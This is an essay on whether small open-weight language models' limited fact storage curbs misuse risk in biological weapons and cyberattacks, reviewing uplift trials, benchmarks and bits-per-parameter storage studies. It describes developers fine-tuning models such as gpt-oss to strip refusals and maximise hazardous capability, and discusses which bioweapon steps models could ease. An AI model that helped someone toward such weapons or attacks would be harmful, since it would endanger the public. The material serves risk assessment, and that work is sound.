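# Stored knowledge, reasoning and misuse risk in small language models

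## The question and the terms it needs

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known ones run in data centres, but developers also publish small models that anyone can download and use on a laptop. Before publishing one, a developer has to judge what harm a person could do with it. Developers could once make a rough judgement from size, because small models were poor at nearly everything and so were unlikely to be much help with something as hard as making a biological weapon. That assumption needs to be re-examined, because some small models now reason as well as far larger ones did a year or two ago.

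VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, is a case in point. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, set its scores beside those of DeepSeek R1 0528, a model more than 200 times its size that came out about a year earlier. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, the small model scored 91.4 per cent and the large one 87.5. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order reversed: 70.2 for the small model, 81.0 for the large one. (The DeepSeek figures come from published records, so the test conditions may have differed a little.)

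Those numbers give mixed evidence to whoever has to approve the release of such a model. The mathematics result suggests that size no longer limits a model much, while the science result suggests that it still does to some extent. It is unclear whether the remaining limit would hold back someone with bad intentions and an internet connection.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them. A model's size is its number of parameters. VibeThinker-3B has 3 billion and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. Engineers often call all the parameters "the weights", but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights more narrowly, as the parameters that set how strongly the parts of the network connect. Here, a small model is one that has up to roughly 10 billion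 parameters and runs on a laptop or one consumer graphics card.

Training sets the parameters, which start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the real next word more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts and patterns of argument. This first stage, pre-training, takes most of the computing power. Post-training then uses worked examples or rewards for correct answers to shape how the model behaves and reasons.

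An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Open source is a stricter term that usually covers the code and training data too. Being able to alter a model matters as much as being able to run it. Xu and colleagues made VibeThinker-3B by post-training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published, and got strong mathematical ability from it without doing the pre-training themselves. An assessor therefore has to consider what other people could turn a model into, as well as what it does at release.

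Publishing a model also removes most of the developer's later options. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company cannot monitor or cut off copies on other people's machines. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), in which the AI company Thinking Machines explains how it decided to publish its Inkling models, treats release as irreversible for this reason. Before release, the company ran a fine-tuning study, training the model further to find the worst it could be made to do.

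Two engineering techniques make "small" harder to define. The first is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of a model into blocks of parameters called experts and uses only a few of them for each word. The model's active size, the number of parameters it uses for each word, is therefore much lower than its total size. Inkling 2 Mini, which came out in November 2026, has about 26 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active ones, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). It is small by active size and medium-sized by total size, and it runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model completed 48.2 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a test of programming work, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters in total. Bojie Li (2026),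 in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put obscure questions to a large number of models and found that total size is a better guide than active size to how many facts a model stores.

Quantization, the other technique, stores each parameter in fewer bits and therefore less precisely. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) illustrates the demand for smaller models with a 175-billion-parameter model, which at the common setting of 16 bits takes up more than 300 gigabytes and needs several data-centre chips. A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 54 gigabytes at that setting, but the one in PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* takes up 5.9 gigabytes, or less than 2 bits per parameter. A model that fits on a laptop therefore no longer necessarily has a low parameter count. Quantization can also lose stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in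 *Physics of Language Models*, saw no loss at 8 bits per parameter and a large one at 4.

### Storing a fact and working out an answer

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a person's birth year could be any of 500 equally likely years. Asking whether it falls in the first 250 halves the possibilities, and continuing to halve them leaves a single year after at most nine questions, since 2⁹ is 512. The exact amount of information is log₂ 500, or about 8.97 bits. Li does the same calculation for the founding years of institutions. A million unrelated years of this kind would take about 9 million bits, a little over one megabyte, not counting the names they belong to.

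Those bits are a minimum. If nothing else hints at the year, no amount of intelligence will recover it. The opening year of a particular bridge is much the same. A model either stores it in its parameters or has to guess, perhaps helped a little by the style of the bridge.

The provisional name of chemical element 119 is ununennium. It follows an international rule that turns each digit into a syllable (1 is "un", 9 is "enn") and adds "-ium". A model that has stored the rule and the ten syllables can name element 119 without having seen the word, and can name elements 120 and 154 too. It stores the rule once and can use it for each new element, whereas the opening year of a bridge only answers a question about that bridge. Li left element names out of the test of obscure facts because they measure reasoning.

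More computation helps a model reason but does little to supply missing facts. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every word, which gives it more steps of calculation from the same parameters. Thinking Machines credits these extra steps with improving the model's reasoning. But running a layer again will not produce the year a bridge opened if training did not store that year in the parameters.

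Most real questions need both stored knowledge and reasoning, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing the whole 11-point gap on GPQA-Diamond above to storage. In the tables that Xu and colleagues give, Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scores 76.2 on the same questions, while GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion, scores 75.0. A pure test of stored facts should not give the smaller model the higher score. GPQA-Diamond leans towards knowledge, but training still makes a great deal of difference to the score.

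### Closed book, open book and uplift

Stored knowledge means the facts that a model can give from its parameters alone. A closed-book test measures it by asking questions without supplying any other text. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has likened pre-training itself to a closed-book exam in reciting the internet from memory. An open-book test supplies text that contains the answer. Suppose a model is asked what year a bridge opened, first with no other text and then with an encyclopedia article that gives the date. If it gets the year right only with the article, it lacked only the fact. If it is wrong both times, the problem is in how it uses the text it is given.

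Outside examinations, somebody or something has to find the text. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and puts what it finds into the model's input before the model answers. In a search agent, the model issues its own searches, reads the results and decides what to do next, so if two bridges share a name, it can detect the ambiguity and search again. Retrieval can also spoil a closed-book test because, as Li points out, a model with a hidden search tool could score well without having stored the answers. A tester can rule this out for an open-weight model by running it on a computer with no network connection.

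Unlike these tests, uplift involves a person attempting a task. It is how much better the person does with a model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. Suppose that 30 out of 100 beginners complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine, and that 35 out of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a model. The uplift is five percentage points. This comparison matters a good deal for a small model, because correctly reciting a fact adds no uplift if any search engine returns it in seconds.

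Developers often use a different baseline. Thinking Machines asked whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues would call its marginal risk. A model may give real uplift over a search engine and still add no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download.

### Two claims about size

One claim is that a small model's size is itself a safeguard, because limited storage keeps knowledge-heavy hazards out of its reach. Every independent fact takes up storage, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can hold only about 2 bits per parameter. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) predicts that, with memory fixed, adding unrelated facts makes the recall of each one less accurate. On this view, better training will not remove the limit, because it fits more reasoning into a model without reducing the space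 that facts need. Xu and colleagues similarly propose that reasoning compresses into a compact core, while knowledge needs parameters in proportion to its breadth. Li adds that smaller models lose the rarest facts first. A hazard such as a biological weapon requires a great deal of specialist knowledge, so a model of 3 billion parameters would leave gaps or fill them with inventions, however good it was at mathematics.

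The opposing claim is that search and tools make stored knowledge unimportant, since anyone who can download a model can also connect it to the internet. Sean Goedecke, writing about everyday jobs such as handling email on a phone, argues that giving a model a short summary from a search is several orders of magnitude cheaper than relying on one that already holds the facts. Karpathy calls the kind of model this favours a "cognitive core". In a passage quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he describes developers racing to build one with a few billion parameters, giving up encyclopedic knowledge for capability. On this view, reasoning is what matters, and the model size needed for a given benchmark score has been halving about every 3.5 months, a trend known as the growth of capability density. A low parameter count would therefore offer little protection against any hazard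 whose facts are already in print, and less each year.

Both sides can accept that a small model stores less. The quarrel is over how far looking things up can make good the loss, and Goedecke names the main doubt, which is that reasoning may itself depend on a lot of background knowledge. A model with only a thin grasp of a field might search for the wrong thing, or fail to notice that a source is mistaken. Nor is the answer likely to be the same for every hazard, since some need far more specialist knowledge than others. An assessor therefore takes one model and one category of hazard at a time, and works through these steps in order:

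1. Break the hazard down into the facts, the skill and the hands-on work that it requires.
2. Estimate how many facts a model of this size can store.
3. Measure how much this particular model knows.
4. Measure how well it reasons for its size.
5. Test it again with search and tools.
6. Check what leaving hazardous material out of its training achieved.
7. Judge the risk of misuse from the results.

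## Separating what a hazard requires: facts, skill and hands-on work

"Biological weapons" and "cyberattack" are too broad to test a model against. An assessor first has to list what a person would need to cause the harm, since a small model may supply some of those things well and others hardly at all. Most of these needs fall into four categories: widely published facts, rare specialist facts, reasoning (mainly planning and finding faults), and work that is physical or relies on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing.

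Cheese-making is a harmless example of a task that requires common facts, rare facts, reasoning and hands-on work. Thousands of web pages give the temperature for warming the milk, while the behaviour of one starter culture in raw goat's milk might appear in only a couple of trade articles. If a batch turns out bitter, the cheesemaker has to reason back from the taste to a likely cause. Cutting the curd at the right moment takes a feel that comes from practice, and the work also requires milk and a vat, which text can't provide.

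Common and rare facts need separate headings because rare facts could add more uplift over a search engine, and a small model is also more likely to lack them.

In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) recommend a similar division. They want evaluators to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, because existing studies range from written questions to laboratory work and their results cannot be compared directly. Recovery from failure involves both diagnosis and hands-on work, since a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out why, and then redo the work.

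Separating the needs matters because a large gain on one can still leave the whole task unlikely to succeed. Suppose a person has an even chance of meeting each of the four needs, and that the chances are independent. The chance of meeting all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. A model that guaranteed the rare facts would double that to 1 in 8, and the person would still probably fail. Guaranteeing one need divides the overall chance by the person's previous chance of meeting it, so a model helps most with whatever the person was least likely to manage alone. Real needs are not independent (clear instructions prevent some failed attempts at the bench, for example), so the arithmetic is only an illustration. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) call for this kind of whole-chain analysis, covering materials, specialised skills and laboratories as well as information.

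### Biological weapons and cyberattack

People who assess AI risks usually say that biological weapons require a lot of knowledge. Cyberattacks also require knowledge, but they depend more on skill and on running tools, and they need no laboratory. The attacker tries a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, and often learns within seconds whether a step has worked.

An OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), lets us compare the two hazards in a single model. That model, gpt-oss, is not small, with about 120 billion parameters. Because anyone would be able to alter it once OpenAI published its weights, the researchers first tested versions altered to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

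Web browsing helped the altered model in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity. Most of its improvement in biology came from browsing and from no longer refusing to answer. On hacking puzzles, it did not try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing helped it progress only 4 per cent of the time. More stored knowledge would have prevented few of its failures, which typically came from wasting time on long-running commands, using tools clumsily and abandoning promising approaches too early. In a harder test on simulated computer networks, every model that Wallace and colleagues tried scored zero unless it received hints. Those scores date from August 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do, but the kinds of failure are still informative.

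In cyberattacks, repeated attempts can partly make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group working in private, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Small models are cheap to run, so assessors should consider what they can do in hundreds of attempts as well as in a single attempt.

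Biology also requires more than knowledge, because a growing part of it is done in specialised software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models at RAND, an American research organisation. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked to name a suitable program for a given function. All seven did worse when given a realistic design problem and left to work out which function it required. Most could not run the programs with perfect consistency, and the failures often came from mishandling data or making errors while working unsupervised. Giving the models more biological detail did not reliably help. gpt-oss had similar problems with hacking.

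Biology and cyberattack therefore differ in degree, but the difference matters for a small model. A shortage of stored facts should limit it more in biology than in cyberattack. Improvements in reasoning and tool use, which developers keep fitting into fewer parameters, are more directly relevant to cyberattack.

### Long answers and faulty protocols

Within biology, gpt-oss was good at some kinds of task and poor at others. Wallace and colleagues used four main tests. One requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which are marked against a detailed rubric. Human experts score roughly 20 per cent on it, and the altered model beat them. The released version scored about zero because it refused to answer. Another test has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where the answer most experts choose is right 80 per cent of the time.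 The altered model did well here too, scoring one point higher than o3, a leading OpenAI model of the time that beat it on the other three tests.

The remaining two tests require the model to find the fault in a protocol, the written list of steps for an experiment. One uses published protocols and has a human baseline of 54 per cent, the score of an expert who does better than 80 per cent of colleagues. OpenAI built the other, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures that biologists with doctorates had used themselves and that appear nowhere online. The biologists introduced a mistake, described the result, and asked what had gone wrong. gpt-oss remained far below the experts at debugging protocols, although OpenAI had tried to improve that ability specifically.

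This looks like a division between facts and reasoning. A long answer earns marks for each relevant point, so broad knowledge helps a lot. Finding a fault requires working through the procedure mentally and inferring which mistake would produce the result described, and an unpublished procedure can't be looked up. Choosing the most common of many independent answers did not raise gpt-oss's troubleshooting score either, which suggests that more attempts at the same question do not make up for what the model lacks.

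Other tests, however, put models ahead of experts at troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, against 22.1 per cent for virologists answering within their own fields. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts o3 ahead of 94 per cent of the virologists. The two results come from different questions and different comparisons, one with an average specialist and the other with a strong one, so neither alone shows whether models can find faults.

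The result on tacit knowledge also needs careful interpretation because the test was multiple-choice. Some of the questions have answers that a person might get only by tracking down the scientist who wrote a paper, or by knowing people in the field. But somebody had to put each answer into words to write the question. A model that picks the right answer has therefore shown that it knows, or can find, a rare fact, but not that it can give anyone a steady hand or the ability to recognize a healthy dish of cells.

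Wallace and colleagues evaluated gpt-oss with web browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on such tests. The scores with browsing estimate what a determined person could get from a web connection and a model that had seen less biology in training than OpenAI's usual models. They don't measure how much biology the model stores. To find out whether a smaller model's size holds it back, an assessor would have to run the same questions with and without browsing.

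### Novices working at a computer

A model's own score is only indirect evidence of uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift directly, for biology work done entirely on a computer. They recruited two groups with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long coding task each, with or without models. The questions came from eight benchmarks, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

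Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times the original level. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds, meaning right answers per wrong answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, above the 22.2 per cent scored by experts who had only the internet. On a test of knowledge for working with pathogens, it rose from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, above the experts' 31.0. In molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3 per cent, below the experts' 32.5.

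The comparison with experts makes the novices look slightly better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On several benchmarks, the best model working alone also scored higher than the novices who were using models (49.2 per cent against 25.3 in molecular biology), so the novices were missing some correct answers that a model could give.

One of the eight benchmarks showed no gain, and it is the most useful for separating facts from skill. The task was a long design problem in virology, and novices in both groups received the published paper it was based on. Those with only the internet averaged 58.2 per cent and those with models 53.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had little to add because novices who already had the paper needed to read rather than search. If they are right, much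 of the uplift on the other benchmarks came from finding the relevant material, something a small model might also do with retrieval. The evidence is weak, though, because the organisers mistakenly left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

An analysis of the participants' written answers suggests a different explanation, that the models were also helping with the reasoning. It estimated that the models caused a 37-percentage-point increase in the share of answers in which the novice corrected a major error, while independent research hardly changed. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 6 to 67 points.

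### Novices working at a bench

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and the earlier ones were very small. One early pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, compared staff who had an AI reasoning model with staff who had only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report on the pilot, explains that it tested laboratory work rather than work on a computer because skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for people untrained in biology.

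*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The trial put 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus that researchers use as a harmless stand-in, and measuring genetic material. The organisers set goals but gave no procedures, and participants had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the samples did not know which group had made them.

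The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). On that measure, the models gave no detectable uplift.

The models helped most with growing cells. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly. There was also no significant gain in producing the virus.

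The trial's results do not rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent on the core tasks, but with so few successes they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was likely 1.4 times as high with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices, predicting success rates of 12 per cent on the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk drew closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

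Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one might expect when the difficulty lies in handling equipment or judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Forty per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for advice. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

A lack of hands-on skill seems to explain only part of the poor results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made the bench work look like the obstacle.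 But many had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used components and a method that could have worked, and the 12 who finished make up 41 per cent of that group.

The models had often given bad advice at that step, so some of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was the model's faulty reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Nobody can know how many of the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. Still, a repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift, and the 2025 result is no reassurance about a small model that now reasons as well as the large models of summer 2025.

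### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers disagree about how reassuring the need for hands-on work should be. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. They point to a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. From these cases they identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put them into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. One was Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that is far from small, with 405 billion parameters.

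Peppin and colleagues had reviewed the evidence a year earlier and found it limited. One much-cited classroom exercise suggested that chatbots could help students plan a biological attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Two larger studies with such a group, of 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. All three measured information and written plans, and Peppin and colleagues stress that a plan is an early step in a long process. An attacker must still obtain materials, use a well-equipped laboratory and carry out difficult procedures. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access required.

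That criticism also applies to much of RAND's argument. Conversations with a model can show that its instructions are accurate, but not whether a person using it is more likely to succeed than someone using a search engine. A bomb-maker's success with chemistry is also uncertain evidence about biology, where living material can fail for reasons nobody sees.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that tacit knowledge, or everything learned at the bench, should not be treated as a single obstacle. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is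 a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

In the laboratory trial, more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Basic bench skill therefore looks like a weak barrier, even without help from a model. However, only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A person acting alone would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and join the steps into one project. A determined person could also spend far more than four hours a day on it and continue beyond eight weeks.

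The main question is whether the easiest harmful route requires expert judgement or only routine skill, and no public trial can settle that directly. Jia and colleagues also draw a distinction that helps assessors with the part they can test. Some tacit knowledge is physical skill that people cannot learn by reading. Some is judgement that experts have not written down, or have written down somewhere obscure. Once someone records this second kind, it becomes a rare specialist fact that a model could store or find.

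The help someone needs also depends on who they are. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill and may want only speed or advice from a neighbouring field, as Chan and colleagues point out, while an organised group can pool its members' skills. An assessor should therefore establish who the user is before deciding which needs are unmet. The table lists possible sources of help for each need. None of the trials above used a small model, so an assessor has to test whether a given small model provides that help.

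| Need | Parameters | Retrieval | Reasoning | Neither model nor text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely published facts | Yes, but a search engine supplies them as well | Yes | Adds little | Nothing |
| Rare specialist facts | Only if the model has stored them, which is less likely in a small one | Yes, if someone has published them and the search finds them | A few, where they follow from other facts | Facts that specialists have never recorded |
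| Planning, fault-finding and running software | Background knowledge to reason from | Manuals, worked examples and lists of known faults | The main source | Signs that only a person at the bench would notice |
| Physical or tacit work | Descriptions of technique | Written instructions and advice | Advice on a problem that the user describes or photographs | Practice, dexterity, demonstrations, materials and equipment |

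## Estimating how many facts a model of a given size can store

Of the things someone would need from a model to misuse it, rare specialist facts are what the model's size should limit most, so an assessor wants to know roughly how many of them a small model could hold. Nobody can count the facts in ordinary training text, because one fact appears in thousands of wordings and many facts follow from others. Researchers instead use a program to generate invented facts at random, so they know exactly how much information the text contains, and a model can answer correctly only if it has stored the facts.

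### Measuring storage with invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li got their figure of about 2 bits per parameter by training models on biographies of imaginary people. A program gave each person a name, then picked a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random from fixed lists. The list of cities had 200 entries, so a birth city carries log₂ 200 bits of information, or about 7.6. All the attributes together, including a choice between two pronouns, come to 47.6 bits per person. Picking a million names from the 160 million possible ones adds about 7.3 bits per person, so a million biographies contain roughly 55 million bits.

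The program then wrote the facts out in English. It had 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffled the order of the sentences, so the paragraph about a person was almost always different each time that person came up in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on only these paragraphs. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the collections covered between 10,000 and 10 million people.

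Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how much a model had stored from the probability it gave to the correct answer. A model that has stored nothing about a person gives the correct birth city a probability of 1 in 200, so all 7.6 bits are missing. If it gives the correct city a probability of one half, only 1 bit is missing, so it has stored the other 6.6. They added up the stored bits over every person and attribute and divided by the number of parameters. For example, 200 million bits stored in a model with 100 million parameters is 2 bits per parameter. They counted only the words that carry a fact, since predicting the "on" in "was born on" requires no information about the person.

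After 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, the best models stored more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly all of a collection of facts when it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, not one pass through the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a big collection of web pages might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times.

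To test whether models can produce stored facts when asked, Allen-Zhu and Li trained them a little further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could produce most of the stored facts about them. But in their earlier work, when each biography appeared in only one fixed wording, models could recite the paragraphs but answer almost no questions about them. Facts that appear only as exact copies of one sentence may therefore be harder to retrieve than their number of appearances suggests.

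### What raises or lowers the figure

Changes to the network's design made little difference to storage capacity after 1,000 exposures. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied the biography test to models that run their layers four times for each word, and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without the extra computation. Inkling 2 Mini's repeated layers therefore probably don't increase the number of facts it can store.

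Mixture-of-experts models store slightly less per parameter of total size than ordinary models. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 experts that uses only 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each word. It stored 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times less after 100. Total size is therefore a better guide than active size for these models too. Inkling 2 Mini has room for about 40 billion bits based on its total size, whereas an estimate based on active size would be only 6 billion.

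Quantizing the trained models to 8 bits left their capacity at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while quantizing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. Allen-Zhu and Li used one particular quantization tool and suggest that quantizing during training might preserve more, so 0.7 is a result for that tool and not a general limit. File size sets a firmer limit, because no model can hold more bits than its file does. The Ternary Bonsai model's file has less than 2 bits per parameter, so the model cannot store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and its grammar and reasoning have to fit in the file too.

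Useless text can reduce storage much more. In another experiment, only one-eighth of the training text came from the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li wanted the model to learn. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored around 0.05 bits per parameter, about one-twentieth of what it would have stored without the junk. With more repetition, storage rose to about a third of a bit after 300 exposures and three-quarters of a bit after 1,000, though a model trained without junk would have reached 2 bits by then.

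Junk that repeated the lives of the same 1,000 people did not reduce storage of the useful facts, even though it made up seven-eighths of the text. Putting a special symbol in front of every useful biography, much as a Wikipedia page might carry the site's name, cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

### Estimates from other kinds of data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put the capacity higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained very small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so that each symbol carried 11 bits and each string 704. They increased the number of strings until the amount a model stored stopped rising, and took that maximum as its capacity. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average capacity only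 from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what the model has to store in each experiment. With random strings, every symbol counts as information, and the model only has to continue the string. With biographies, the model also uses some of its capacity to learn English sentences, which aren't counted, and to connect each name with the right values in any wording.

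Longer training is a less likely explanation. Morris and colleagues did train for a long time (a collection of 100,000 strings would have been passed through each model about 20,000 times), but Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* and still ended up near 2 bits.

The main result of Basareh and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict the limit. They looked for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) that could memorize a set of facts without mistakes. The facts were random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France", in sets of 45 to 49,920. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each word, and the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. In the larger sets, doubling the number of facts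 increased the necessary width by only about 2. For the largest set, a width of 19 was enough, and the network's layers had just 4,617 parameters in total.

The facts contained about 700,000 bits, so the whole model stored just under 2.2 bits per parameter. Counting only the parameters in the layers would give about 150 bits per parameter, but 99 per cent of the model's parameters, about 316,000, were in a table with a row of 19 numbers for each name in the data. Across the six largest collections, the whole-model figure ranged from 2.04 to 2.19 and appeared to have levelled off.

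*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter, compared with 2 or more in other experiments. It used the method of Morris and colleagues, with its own small models and random data. The figure is the most these models stored from any dataset they were trained on, so a different dataset or longer training might have raised it. Storage again grew roughly in proportion to model size. That relationship therefore looks solid, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the model, the data and the training, and an estimate of it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

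Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured capacity in facts instead of bits, using real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts it could learn with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Capacity rose linearly with model size, and a line fitted to the smallest models correctly predicted the capacity of one eight times larger. They then repeated the exercise with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. Memorizing all of it, with 100 passes through the data, would take a model of about 1,000 billion parameters, or roughly 67 per fact, not counting the table that represents individual words.

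### Facts that follow from other facts

All of these limits apply to independent facts. Many real-world facts follow from one another, like the element names that a model can build from one rule, so a model that reasons well might store fewer facts and work out the rest. *The Cost of Compression* gives a way to calculate how much storage this saves.

If a set of unrelated questions each have ten equally likely answers, storing one answer takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, so a memory of 160 bits holds about 48 answers. If the same memory must hold 100 answers, each gets only 1.6 bits, and more than a quarter of the replies will be wrong whatever encoding the model uses. If each answer settles five questions through rules the model has already learned, the 48 stored answers cover 240 questions, but a 49th independent answer still needs another 3.32 bits.

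The general formula separates coverage from storage. Let N be the number of possible questions, K the number of possible answers to each, M the number of independent facts seen in training, c the number of questions that each fact settles, and B the memory in bits. The share of wrong answers is then at least

(cM/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − cM/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where δ(B/M) is the lowest error rate possible when each fact gets B/M bits. The first part is the error on questions that the facts cover, and the second is the error from guessing at the rest. Better reasoning raises c, so the facts cover more questions. It does not change B/M, the space available for each fact.

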